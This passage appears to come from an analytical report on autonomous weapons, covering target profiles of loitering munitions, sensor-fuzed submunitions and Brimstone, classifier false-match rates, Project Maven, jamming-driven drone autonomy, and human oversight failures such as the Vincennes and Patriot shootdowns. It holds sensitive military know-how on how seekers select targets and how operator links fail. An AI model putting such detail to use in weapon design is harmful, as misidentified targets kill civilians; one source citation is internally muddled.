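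Watts and Bode, citing IAI, report that the Harpy can automatically break off its dive and return to circling if the radar shuts down. This is its best-documented safeguard, and it should prevent accidents like the one in Sofia, since a slow aircraft with hours of fuel can wait for the signal to return. It can't wait forever, and most loitering weapons destroy themselves if they find no target. Operators can program the Harpy NG to attack a secondary target or to ditch in a chosen area, and that choice affects the risk to people living nearby.

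An older FlightGlobal report conflicts with this account. It describes a Harpy that can attack radars after they have switched off. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the Harpy. A munition could, for instance, store the location of the signal or use a camera to find the antenna. Attacking a silent radar would remove the enemy's easiest defence, which is to switch the radar off. But the munition would be diving at a stored location after the profile has stopped matching, and a mobile radar may have driven away by then.

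Whether an operator can call a Harpy back depends on the version. IAI's current Harpy brochure, unlike its Harop brochure, lists no way for an operator to abort an attack. According to FlightGlobal, China ordered a version with a datalink that lets an operator on the ground or in an aircraft assign the munition to a specific emitter. FlightGlobal describes a plan for a "squadron" of these Harpys to circle together and receive updates on targets in order of priority. An operator who can assign targets this way may still be unable to cancel an attack.

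| Munition | What it homes on | What an operator can do after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy, as advertised in 2025 | Radar signals | Nothing advertised |
| Harpy with datalink (early 2000s) | Radar signals, with a camera added | Assign it to a particular radar |
| Harpy NG | Radar signals over a wider range of frequencies | Approve or abort, in one of two modes that SIPRI lists |
| Mini Harpy | Radar signals or a camera picture | Approve or stop the attack, if the force chooses that mode |
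| Harop | A camera picture (accounts differ on radar) | Choose the target, and abort until seconds before impact |

Watts and Bode quote an account in which the Mini Harpy attacks without approval only when it follows a radar signal, and needs an operator when it uses its camera. If the software enforced this, the weapon could attack on its own only with its more selective sensor, the radar seeker. IAI mentions no such restriction in its advertising.

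### The Harop and its operator

IAI developed the Harop from the Harpy, replacing the radar seeker with a camera and the autonomous guidance with an operator, according to The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022). The Harop flies by itself to a holding area. An operator then directs it to the target area, picks a target on the video, and orders the attack. The munition tracks the target and dives. Bode and Watts count four points at which a person can exercise control: choosing the area, changing the flight path, inspecting the target, and calling off the strike. After calling off a strike, the operator can send the same Harop to attack again.

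Other analysts think the Harop can still home on radar by itself, and SIPRI credits it with both modes. Bode and Watts suggest it may be technically able to do so while its users keep an operator in the loop, but they warn that nobody can tell from public material how any force sets its munitions. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan reportedly flew old biplanes by remote control towards Armenian air defences, and Harops attacked the radars that switched on to track them. Published accounts differ on whether the Harops homed on the radar signals or operators steered them by video.

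Azerbaijan's use of the Harop in April 2016 is better documented. According to SIPRI, its forces reportedly kept an operator in the loop and hit six Armenian military targets, including artillery, air defence systems, a runway and a bus full of volunteers. An Armenian spokesman said seven people on the bus died.

A Harpy would not have attacked the bus, because a bus transmits no signal that a radar library would contain. The bus became a possible target only because of the people it was carrying. The Harop could attack it because an operator chose it, so the operator's judgement replaced the radar library as the limit on targets. That judgement can be right, and SIPRI counts the bus among the military targets. But the operator cannot tell from a camera image of a bus who is on board, and has to learn that from another source.

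## How well machines recognise targets in tests and in war

A Harop operator can recognise a bus on the screen at a glance, but software has to infer what a vehicle is from heat, shape or radar echoes, because buses and tanks, unlike radars, do not transmit a signal that identifies them. Engineers have tried specifying the readings that a tank should produce, and training software on labelled pictures of tanks and other objects.

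### Submunitions with written profiles

During the Cold War, NATO armies wanted to destroy large numbers of Soviet-bloc tanks quickly. One result was the sensor-fuzed submunition, a small warhead that scans the ground as it falls and fires if something fits its target profile. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) describes how a bomb or shell opens above the target area and releases the submunitions, which slow down under a parachute or on small wings. They spin as they fall, so their sensors trace a spiral that tightens as they near the ground. When a warhead fires, it sends a slug of metal down through the vehicle's thin roof armour.

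The American CBU-105 bomb carries ten BLU-108 canisters, each of which releases four warheads called skeets. A skeet's laser and infrared sensors can detect a vehicle's shape and heat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBU-105 SFW*. If it finds no vehicle, it destroys itself after eight seconds or at about 15 metres above the ground. If that fails, its battery runs down within minutes, leaving it inert. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell releases two submunitions, which search 35,000 square metres using infrared sensors and millimetre-wave radar.

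Engineers can state some target profiles in words. The submunitions of the BONUS Mk II, a Swedish-French shell, measure an object's heat and use a laser to measure its outline, rejecting anything too high, too low or too wide. A lawyer could ask for those limits and work out which lorries fall within them. But a profile that people can read may still be crude. Jenzen-Jones writes that most sensor-fuzed munitions of the time had only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, though newer models did better.

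As with the CAPTOR mine, much depends on where the weapon is used. If a submunition accepts one civilian vehicle in five as a target, the chance that at least one fits its profile is 89% on a street with ten civilian vehicles in the search area, and zero on a ridge with none.

### What investigators found in Iraq and Yemen

American forces first used these weapons in combat in Iraq in 2003. SADARM, an artillery version, destroyed 48 vehicles with 108 shells, according to Jenzen-Jones, while Human Rights Watch's *Coalition Conduct in the Ground War* counts 121 shells. Each shell holds two submunitions, so about one submunition in five destroyed a vehicle. Neither source accounts for the rest. Some probably found no target and destroyed themselves, as designed, and at least one landed without exploding. Human Rights Watch wrote that further research was needed to establish the weapon's effects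 on civilians.

An American division called SADARM a "winner", and commanders asked for it in place of massed artillery against stationary vehicles. This preference may also have benefited civilians. In the Nadir district of al-Hilla, an American attack with ordinary cluster shells, whose bomblets do not sense targets, killed 38 civilians and injured 156, according to local elders. A weapon that fired only at vehicles, even with a crude target profile, would probably have hurt far fewer people there.

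Near Kirkuk, an American air controller called in 16 CBU-105s, carrying 640 skeets in total, against Iraqi forces along a four-kilometre ridge. He praised the results and said the bomb left no duds. Textron, the manufacturer, published his account. Jenzen-Jones notes that the available evidence contradicts the claim about duds.

The record from Yemen is much worse. Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2016) documents at least six air strikes in which the Saudi-led coalition used CBU-105s against areas under Houthi control or near civilians. Human Rights Watch found no damaged or destroyed armoured vehicles at any of the strike sites. The bombs injured a woman and two children in their homes in the port of Hodaida, and at least two more civilians near the village of al-Amar. Another strike hit a cement factory's quarry in Amran, more than two kilometres from the nearest military base. Factory staff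 said Houthi forces had occupied two or three small huts on the road to the quarry.

A Textron spokesman said the weapon was made to attack armoured vehicles, not people, and that the company does not choose where air forces drop it. The skeet's profile limits what sets it off, but nothing in the bomb stops a pilot from dropping it where there are no tanks. Skeets that find no match explode about 15 metres above whatever is below. Jenzen-Jones asks whether the warhead still forms its slug when it destroys itself, and what happens if it is not pointing at the target area. Skeets that correctly rejected everything they scanned may therefore have hurt the people in Hodaida, but a false match with a warm car is also possible. The published evidence does not settle which happened.

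At Amran, factory workers photographed three canisters with eight skeets still attached. If the aircraft dropped one bomb, a fifth of its skeets failed to launch. Eight failures would amount to 1%, the limit in American export rules, only if the aircraft had dropped 20 bombs. But the rules count only submunitions that fail "after arming", and a skeet cannot arm until its canister releases it. The seller could therefore exclude these eight skeets from the failure rate, while people who live near the quarry could include them.

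The cluster munition treaty exempts SMArt 155 because its two submunitions are heavy, self-destructing and built to attack single objects. The shell had not been used in combat when Jenzen-Jones wrote in 2021. Ukrainian gunners have since fired it, including in the Soledar area, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian artillerymen use SMArt 155 rounds in Soledar area*. The Armourer's Bench's *Top Attack SMArt155 In Ukraine* found few easily verifiable videos of its use. A careful count of what these shells hit, and what they flew over and rejected, would be the best available test of a modern written profile.

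### Brimstone's two forms of control

Brimstone is a British missile for fast jets, designed to find tanks without the crew's help. In *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, a squadron leader's briefing, Mulholland (2006) explains that the missile's radar scans the ground ahead and its software detects vehicles and classifies them as armoured personnel carriers, air defence units, self-propelled guns or main battle tanks. Before launch, the crew enters the target's position and the points at which the missile should start searching, stop searching and destroy itself. When a salvo is fired at a column, each missile attacks a different vehicle.

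In 2005 trials, the Royal Air Force fired 22 missiles and scored 21 hits. With so few shots, the underlying hit rate could be from 77% to almost 100%, at 95% confidence. As with the radar-homing missiles, hits alone do not show the false match rate. Measuring it would require flying the seeker over many lorries, tractors and buses and counting how many it accepted as targets.

Brimstone entered service in 2005, when British forces were fighting insurgents rather than tank armies. Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* says that the rules of engagement now required a person to watch the strike until impact. A school bus full of children, it explains, has much the same radar signature as a pickup truck full of insurgents. In 2007 the air force issued an urgent request for a laser seeker, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).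 From 2008 a crew could mark a target with a laser, and the missile would home in on the reflected light.

The air force replaced a target-class limit with an autonomy limit because British crews now wanted to hit pickup trucks, which are outside the four classes in the 2006 briefing, not because the radar confused tanks with buses. Engineers could have widened the profile to include pickups, but a pickup is a military objective only because of how people use it, which radar cannot detect. In the earlier model, narrowing the profile achieves almost nothing in this case, and almost any competent reviewer does better.

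The Royal Air Force used Brimstone's autonomous mode again in Libya in 2011, when tanks returned as targets. It fired about two dozen of the missiles in one salvo at a large group of armoured vehicles near Sebha, and radar guided each missile to a separate target. The crews saw seven or eight vehicles burning, but the full assessment was still to come. Over 120 Brimstones were fired in Libya, and Defense Media Network gives a reported success rate of 98%. That figure covers mostly laser-guided shots, and it measures whether the missile hit what it was aimed at, so a hit on the wrong vehicle would count as a success.

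A 2011 British doctrine note, which Article 36 quotes, makes a similar distinction. It judged that some autonomy was "probably achievable now" against easily distinguished targets in uncluttered places, and that data from Brimstone would help. It expected the data to be of little use in the cluttered cities and coasts where it thought future unmanned systems would operate.

Later versions offer both forms of control. MBDA's data sheet *Brimstone* (2017) advertises an operator in the loop "to meet restrictive rules of engagement" as well as a fire-and-forget mode. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2023) still lists the fire-and-forget mode, along with laser guidance for stationary targets and combined laser and radar guidance for fast vehicles in clutter. Whether a person approves each target now depends on the mode selected and the crew's orders.

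### How training draws the boundary

Engineers train a classifier on thousands of images, each with a label such as "tank" or "truck". The software uses a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, to turn an image into a score for each label. The training program compares the scores with the correct labels, changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. Engineers then test the classifier on images that they kept out of the training.

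Someone has to choose how high the score for "tank" must be before the weapon may strike. The table shows the effect of that choice in an imaginary case. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 0 for other vehicles and 3 for tanks.

| Threshold | Tanks accepted | Other vehicles accepted | Other vehicles accepted if their scores rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
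| 1 | 98% | 16% | 50% |
| 2 | 84% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The middle columns show the same trade-off as the two settings of Douer and Meyer's classifier. The last column shows what happens if the other vehicles in the war zone look somewhat more like tanks than those in the test did, perhaps because they carry tarpaulins or the drone films them from a different height. False matches triple at the lowest threshold and rise seventeenfold at the highest. The highest threshold still produces the fewest false matches, but its results differ most, proportionally, from those in the test.

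This weakens the comparison between the narrow and broad profiles in the worked example. If the scores of non-targets rose by one standard deviation, the narrow profile's false match rate would rise from 0.1% to about 1.8%, and an unsupervised weapon that met 990 non-targets would make about 18 wrong strikes instead of one. The broad profile's rate would rise from 5% to 26%. A reviewer would then have to catch 93% of the broad weapon's wrong matches, instead of 98%, to keep its wrong strikes as low as the narrow weapon's. The narrow profile would keep its advantage, but a commander who relied on the test would underestimate the number of people at risk.

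An engineer writes the target profile for BONUS, for instance as a maximum width, whereas a learned classifier derives its profile from training images. The classifier's weights reflect anything that distinguished the tank images from the others. If most of the tanks stood on sand and most of the lorries on asphalt, sand may raise the "tank" score. Nobody can find this unintended rule by reading the weights. Engineers can test for it by showing the software a lorry on sand, but only if they think of the possibility.

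Objects missing from the training set are another problem. A common design converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the labels it has. Suppose the only labels are "tank" and "truck", and an image scores 9 for "tank" and 7 for "truck". The standard formula depends only on the gap between the scores, and gives 88% for "tank". An ambulance seen from an odd angle might score 2 and 0, which is weak evidence for either label, but it would also get 88% for "tank" because the gap is the same. Engineers can reduce this risk by adding an "other" label with many examples, or by rejecting images whose raw scores are all low. Each remedy needs its own threshold, which will also reject some real tanks.

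To test whether a classifier rejects unfamiliar objects, engineers have to leave whole kinds of object out of its training and then show them to the software. To establish with 95% confidence that the false match rate is below 0.1%, they need to test about 3,000 different non-targets and get no false matches. Thirty video frames of one lorry do not count as thirty non-targets. Those 3,000 cover only one set of conditions. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three viewing heights make 60 combinations, and testing each separately would take 180,000 non-targets.

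### Project Maven, in 2024 and since

The best-known public comparison of learned classifiers with people concerns Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that uses AI to find objects in military imagery. York (2024), in *NYT*, an article for the Kyiv Independent, cites Bloomberg figures showing that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with Maven's rate falling to 30% in snow. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, gives the same 84% and 60% for tests with analysts of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate drops in other settings.

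These figures give the share of tanks that people and software recognised, so they show how many lawful targets the software would miss, but not its false match rate. Software that labelled every object "tank" would score 100%. The drop in recognition in snow, from 60% to 30%, allows a rough estimate of the danger of false matches, on the same bell-curve assumptions as before. It means that snow pushed the average tank's score about 0.8 standard deviations towards the scores of non-targets. A commander could recover the 60% by lowering the threshold by that amount, but a false match rate of 5% would then rise to about 19%.

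The figures are also old. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system has by all accounts improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024. The software platform now displays Maven's results, and American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Computer-vision software marks possible targets with a yellow box on live video, and people check the labels.

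The evidence of improvement is mostly about speed. In those exercises, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An unnamed official credited computer vision with making targeting ten times faster and language models with making it a further five times faster. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief on Maven and the corps, treats their work as an example of the armed forces using commercial software well. A faster system can also be more accurate, but the number of targets struck does not show how many of the yellow boxes were wrong.

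American officials may have better data. The Department of War inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* makes one recommendation, but both the report and the recommendation are classified. Outsiders therefore know very little about how Maven performs now, although they know how it performed on tanks in snow before 2024.

Maven labels objects but does not attack them itself. A person can then order an attack from the same screen, so Maven's mistakes do harm only if that person accepts them. If a drone with its own classifier loses contact with its operator and keeps searching, nobody can check its labels before it attacks.

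### Drones that guide themselves in Ukraine

Jamming has driven a shift towards self-guiding drones in Ukraine. An operator steers an ordinary attack drone by radio, and a jammer near the target overwhelms the signal. As the drone closes from one kilometre to 100 metres from the jammer, the jamming it receives becomes a hundred times stronger, while the operator's signal, sent from perhaps ten kilometres away, hardly changes. The link therefore tends to fail in the last seconds, while the operator is still steering the drone onto the target.

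One remedy is for the operator to pick the target on the video, after which software keeps it in the centre of the picture until impact. Another approach, for fixed targets, works over much longer distances. York cites an unnamed source who told CNN that some of Ukraine's long-range drones use AI to stay accurate under jamming. Each carries a computer with satellite and terrain data and follows a route that planners set in advance. An analyst told CNN that such a drone does not need contact with satellites.

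The source, who has reasons to advertise these drones, claimed that they strike "with meters of precision". That describes how close they land to their targets when they arrive. Calculating a hit rate would also require the number launched, including those that crashed or that air defences shot down. York also reports that Ukraine's attacks had disrupted 12–14% of Russia's refining capacity. Enough drones got through to do damage, but a few accurate drones or many inaccurate ones could have achieved the same result.

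Neither kind of guidance makes a drone autonomous for the purposes of the two limits, because a person has already chosen the target. The ICRC explicitly excludes "locking on" to pre-defined targets from its definition of an autonomous weapon.

| Drone or missile | What a person chooses | What the software does | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range drone with terrain matching | A particular building | Finds the way there | No |
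| Drone with last-stretch guidance | A particular vehicle, on video | Keeps that vehicle in view | No |
| Brimstone in its radar mode | An area and a class | Picks a vehicle in the area | Yes |
| Drone that searches with a learned classifier | An area and a label | Picks whatever scores highly enough | Yes |

The boundary between the second and fourth rows can blur in flight. Smoke or trees may briefly hide the chosen vehicle, and when a vehicle reappears the software has to determine whether it is the same one. Software that only looks for a similar pattern may settle on a neighbouring lorry, so the drone carries out a strike the operator did not approve. The HARM in 1991 probably switched to the B-52's radar in a similar way. If the link has failed, nobody can call off the strike. The risk grows with the time between the choice and the impact, so a rule could limit that time. A drone at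 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in ten seconds, and little is likely to change in that time.

Lost links between drones and their operators create pressure to let software choose targets as well as guide the drones over the last stretch. Suppose that 30 drones in a force of 100 keep their link to the end, 30 lose it after the operator has picked a target, and 40 lose it earlier. If operators hit with 90% of the first group, they hit 27 targets. Guidance software that hits with 60% of the second group adds 18. The last 40 drones are useless unless software may also choose their targets. If it hit something with 60% of them, it would add 24 more hits. The enemy can enlarge this last group by jamming further forward.

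A limit on autonomy becomes harder to maintain as jamming improves because it depends on a radio link, which a limit on target classes does not need. According to York, one of Maven's main goals in 2024 was automatic target detection that could be combined with drones to produce swarms that find and destroy targets with minimal human input. If armed forces use such swarms, the classifier on board becomes the main limit on what the drones attack.

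### Whether a learned class can bind

A rule that permits attacks only on vehicles was written with mines in mind. It assumes that a designer sets the class of target and that the class doesn't change, but neither assumption is safe for software. Mulholland's briefing already listed further seeker algorithms for Brimstone, covering air defences, sea targets, urban environments and man-made structures. The briefing's naval targets include the Boston Whaler and the Zodiac, makes of small boat that many civilians also use. New software could turn a missile for armoured vehicles into one for small boats without changing how it looks from outside.

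Updates can also loosen the other limits. The Brimstone 3A's battery allows 30% more engagement time than the previous version's, and the missile's maximum range has grown by more than 20%, according to Janes. A commander who had judged the older missile acceptable for use in a certain valley would need to assess the new one separately.

Air forces also update the signal libraries of radar-homing weapons, but an engineer can compare two versions of a library line by line and see which radar someone has added. Comparing a classifier's weights before and after retraining gives no readable list of what changed. New images meant to help it recognise tanks in snow may also change how it scores snow-covered tractors. The overall false match rate can hide such changes. Suppose ambulances make up 1% of the test images, and the new version accepts 5% of them where the old one accepted none. That adds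 only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate, which may still have fallen.

Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* argues that users need to understand a weapon's target profile, including what may trigger it by mistake, and that machine learning makes this a particular concern. It criticises the British policy for not mentioning the point. If nobody can describe what the software counts as a tank, a "tanks only" rule restricts how people label the software more than it restricts what the weapon attacks.

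The usual reply is that engineering discipline can restore the limit. An army can lock the model by freezing its weights before launch and recording a digital fingerprint of them, so that any later change is detectable. It can also treat each new version as a new weapon and repeat the tests. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, ask how much testing AI-enabled military systems need over their whole life, and expect the answer to differ considerably from that for other systems. The testing burden would be heavy. If every update needed 180,000 new non-targets, an army could not update weekly to keep up with an enemy that changes its camouflage every week. It is also unclear whether outsiders could confirm that the software in the field matches the fingerprint.

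A narrow target list also makes a weapon easier to test. If the list names six models of tank instead of "military vehicles", engineers can photograph all six from every side and concentrate the remaining tests on whatever looks most like them. However, the weapon can then strike fewer lawful targets, and adding a seventh model would require another round of training and testing.

Designers could also add a written check before the learned classifier. The drone would first measure an object's length, height and heat, as BONUS does, and pass only objects within fixed limits to the classifier, which would accept or reject them. Because an object must pass both checks, retraining the classifier could never make the weapon strike something the written check excludes, such as a person on foot or a bicycle. An inspector could test the written check with real objects, much as one can test a mine's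 fuse with weights, and would need to repeat the test only if someone changed that check. A bus is large and warm enough to pass the written check, so its safety would still depend on the classifier.

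## Human operators in accident reports and experiments

When a drone's classifier mistakes a bus for a tank, a person watching may still stop the strike. The value of an autonomy limit depends on how often people catch such mistakes. The evidence comes from accident investigations, which describe a few fatal decisions second by second, and from experiments, which record thousands of decisions with no lives at stake.

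### The crew of USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner approaching it over the southern Persian Gulf on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains a report by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and comments on it by more senior officers. Fogarty's team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data recordings and found that they conflicted. The ship's air defence system, Aegis, had tracked the airliner accurately, but the crew had misidentified it.

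The misunderstanding began with IFF (identification friend or foe), a system that sends a radio query to an aircraft and reads the coded reply. A sailor queried the airliner soon after take-off and received a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The airliner was not sending that code. The sailor had set the query to cover Bandar Abbas, which is also a military airfield, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away. The reply may therefore have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification.

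Flight 655 was climbing steadily. The petty officer who called out information about it reported that it was descending towards the ship, although his screen would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without looking at the console directly in front of him. A Navy medical team attributed the false reports to fatigue, stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of a story reject data that don't fit it.

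The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision, while his ship was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. He had already held his fire once, when his adviser wanted to engage at 20 miles. American commanders in the Gulf also had orders that made restraint harder. After an earlier disaster aboard another ship, the Stark, their superiors had told them they did not have to be shot at before responding.

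The senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably would not have settled the matter either way, and held Iran mainly responsible. Neither was neutral, since Crist commanded the American forces in the region and Crowe was a Navy officer.

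The model assumes that a machine makes the wrong match and a person may catch it, but aboard the Vincennes the crew made the wrong match themselves. They reported a false altitude even though Aegis had supplied the correct one. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew overrode it, but Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", which remained a matter for human judgement.

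### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews made the opposite mistake and trusted their system too much. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, the batteries' task was to shoot down ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against radar-homing (anti-radiation) missiles, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. In effect, the Patriots had a target-class limit that excluded crewed aircraft.

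The British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot battery shot it down. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. The Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles that Iraq was known to have.

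The Tornado did not reply to the Patriot's IFF query, probably because a power supply had failed without triggering a warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of the airspace.

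The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", concentrating on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The target-class limit failed because the profile for a missile also matched an aircraft. Human supervision failed because the crew relied on the same radar track and missing IFF reply as the software. A tighter profile would probably have saved the Tornado whatever the crew did. More time or a link to headquarters might also have saved it, but only if the crew had been willing to doubt what the screen showed.

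US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed their procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that the rules of engagement were not robust enough, and also blamed the wide classification criteria (Caplin, 2004). The two conclusions are compatible, because a crew can follow its procedures and still kill the wrong people.

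In April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the two incidents killed three people.

The Defense Science Board gives figures that accident reports usually lack. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, and Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,500 sorties. The Patriots also engaged nine ballistic missiles, so nearly one in five of their eleven targets was friendly. The board estimated that the 60 or so batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny failure rate could produce accidents.

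The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks but not skies with many friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing the encrypted IFF system, which had performed badly in exercises before the war. Finally, it called for better links between air defence units, because without them "a Patriot battery on the battlefield can be very much alone".

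### USS Gettysburg and the jets over Kuwait

In December 2025 the US Navy published its investigation of a similar mistake. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The other passed a plane-length or two behind its target. The Gettysburg's crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

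This time the crew lacked good data and did not know it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the data network connecting the ships and jets had failed for about three hours that evening, and that the IFF system had been faulty for weeks. Investigators blamed the "expectation and false belief" that both were working. The crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, so they treated the remaining tracks as unknown.

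The investigators still faulted the people aboard. According to Air Force Times, they found the incident entirely avoidable and wrote that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. In *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command cites too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that too few people challenged the mistake.

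People elsewhere in the strike group could have called off further attacks. The group's military lawyer noticed symbols for friendly aircraft on what the system had labelled a missile, and somebody on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Supervisors with a veto can fail to use it even when they have the information and a working voice link.

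A larger incident followed in the war with Iran. U.S. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March, local time, and that all six crew members survived. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* summarises later reports suggesting that one Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired at all three jets while responding to Iranian drones. Central Command had not confirmed this, so the case does not yet support conclusions about people or machines.

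### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports can't show what share of wrong matches people catch, because they cover only the ones that people did not stop. Patriot crews in 2003 might have seen two friendly aircraft that the software had labelled as missiles and fired at both, a catch rate of zero. They might instead have seen 200 such aircraft and held fire on 198, a catch rate of 99%. The accident reports would look much the same in both cases.

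Public accounts record some cases of restraint. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, and Air Force Times does not explain why. If Flight 655 had turned away while the captain of the Vincennes was holding his fire, no one would have investigated or noticed the delay. Armed forces could fill this gap in the record by logging every match that an operator rejects and, where possible, checking later what the object was.

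Accident reports also miss wrong strikes that nobody investigates. The victims in these cases were airline passengers or allied aircrew, whose governments demanded answers. A mistaken strike on a farmer's truck is less likely to lead to a 152-page report like the one on the Gettysburg. Accident reports probably make human error look more frequent per decision than it is, but they also leave out many errors.

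### Experiments on advice

In an experiment, the researcher knows how many wrong suggestions each person received. Some of the early work concerned the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that controllers can redirect in flight. Engineers tested a simple mock-up of a decision aid and found that more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance. They also found a potential for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. In another experiment, people planning missile strikes used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, although their way of solving the problem did not change measurably. Neither result gives the share of wrong suggestions that people caught. Cummings, an engineer who worked on such aids, argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that designers should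 deal with accountability early, and uses the Vincennes as an example of what can go wrong.

The largest experiment is in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). They tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they answered, received advice and could then change their answer. The instructions attributed the advice to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

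Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew somewhat more, and 16% for those who knew most. Participants switched about three percentage points more often in harder rounds.

These figures measure influence, not how often people caught errors, because they count a person who corrects a mistake the same as one who abandons a right answer. Participants had also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, where chance would give 50%, and taking advice is not obviously a bias for someone who is guessing. A separate set of questions measured only stated trust, and 46% agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans.

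Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had been to university. They report that cadets followed the AI's wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, versus 9.0% for the public. These figures are closer to a catch rate, but they need two corrections.

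Half of the AI's advice was right, so the percentages should be calculated only from rounds with wrong advice. On that basis, and after adjusting for differences such as practice scores, Kahn and colleagues put the rates at 8.3% and 18.2%. The percentages also need correcting for people whose first answer was wrong. When the AI gave the same wrong answer, they kept it, and the count does not treat them as having followed bad advice. Kahn and colleagues say they included only advice that contradicted the person's answer, but their numbers don't fit that. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, we would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice in total, and their analysis includes 516, nearly all of them.

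A rough catch rate is the share of people who started with the right answer minus the share who abandoned it because of wrong advice. The table uses practice scores for the starting share, which probably overstates the catch rate for both groups because the practice rounds had no time limit.

| | West Point cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Gave up a right answer after wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
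| Estimated catch rate | about 69% | about 34% |
| Stated trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Both estimates are far below the break-even catch rate of 0.98 in the worked example. They also include cases where the wrong advice labelled an enemy aircraft as friendly, although only labelling a friendly aircraft as an enemy leads to a wrong strike. The participants had a few minutes' practice and no colleagues to ask, so a trained crew might do much better, though a crew that had gone without sleep for two days might do worse.

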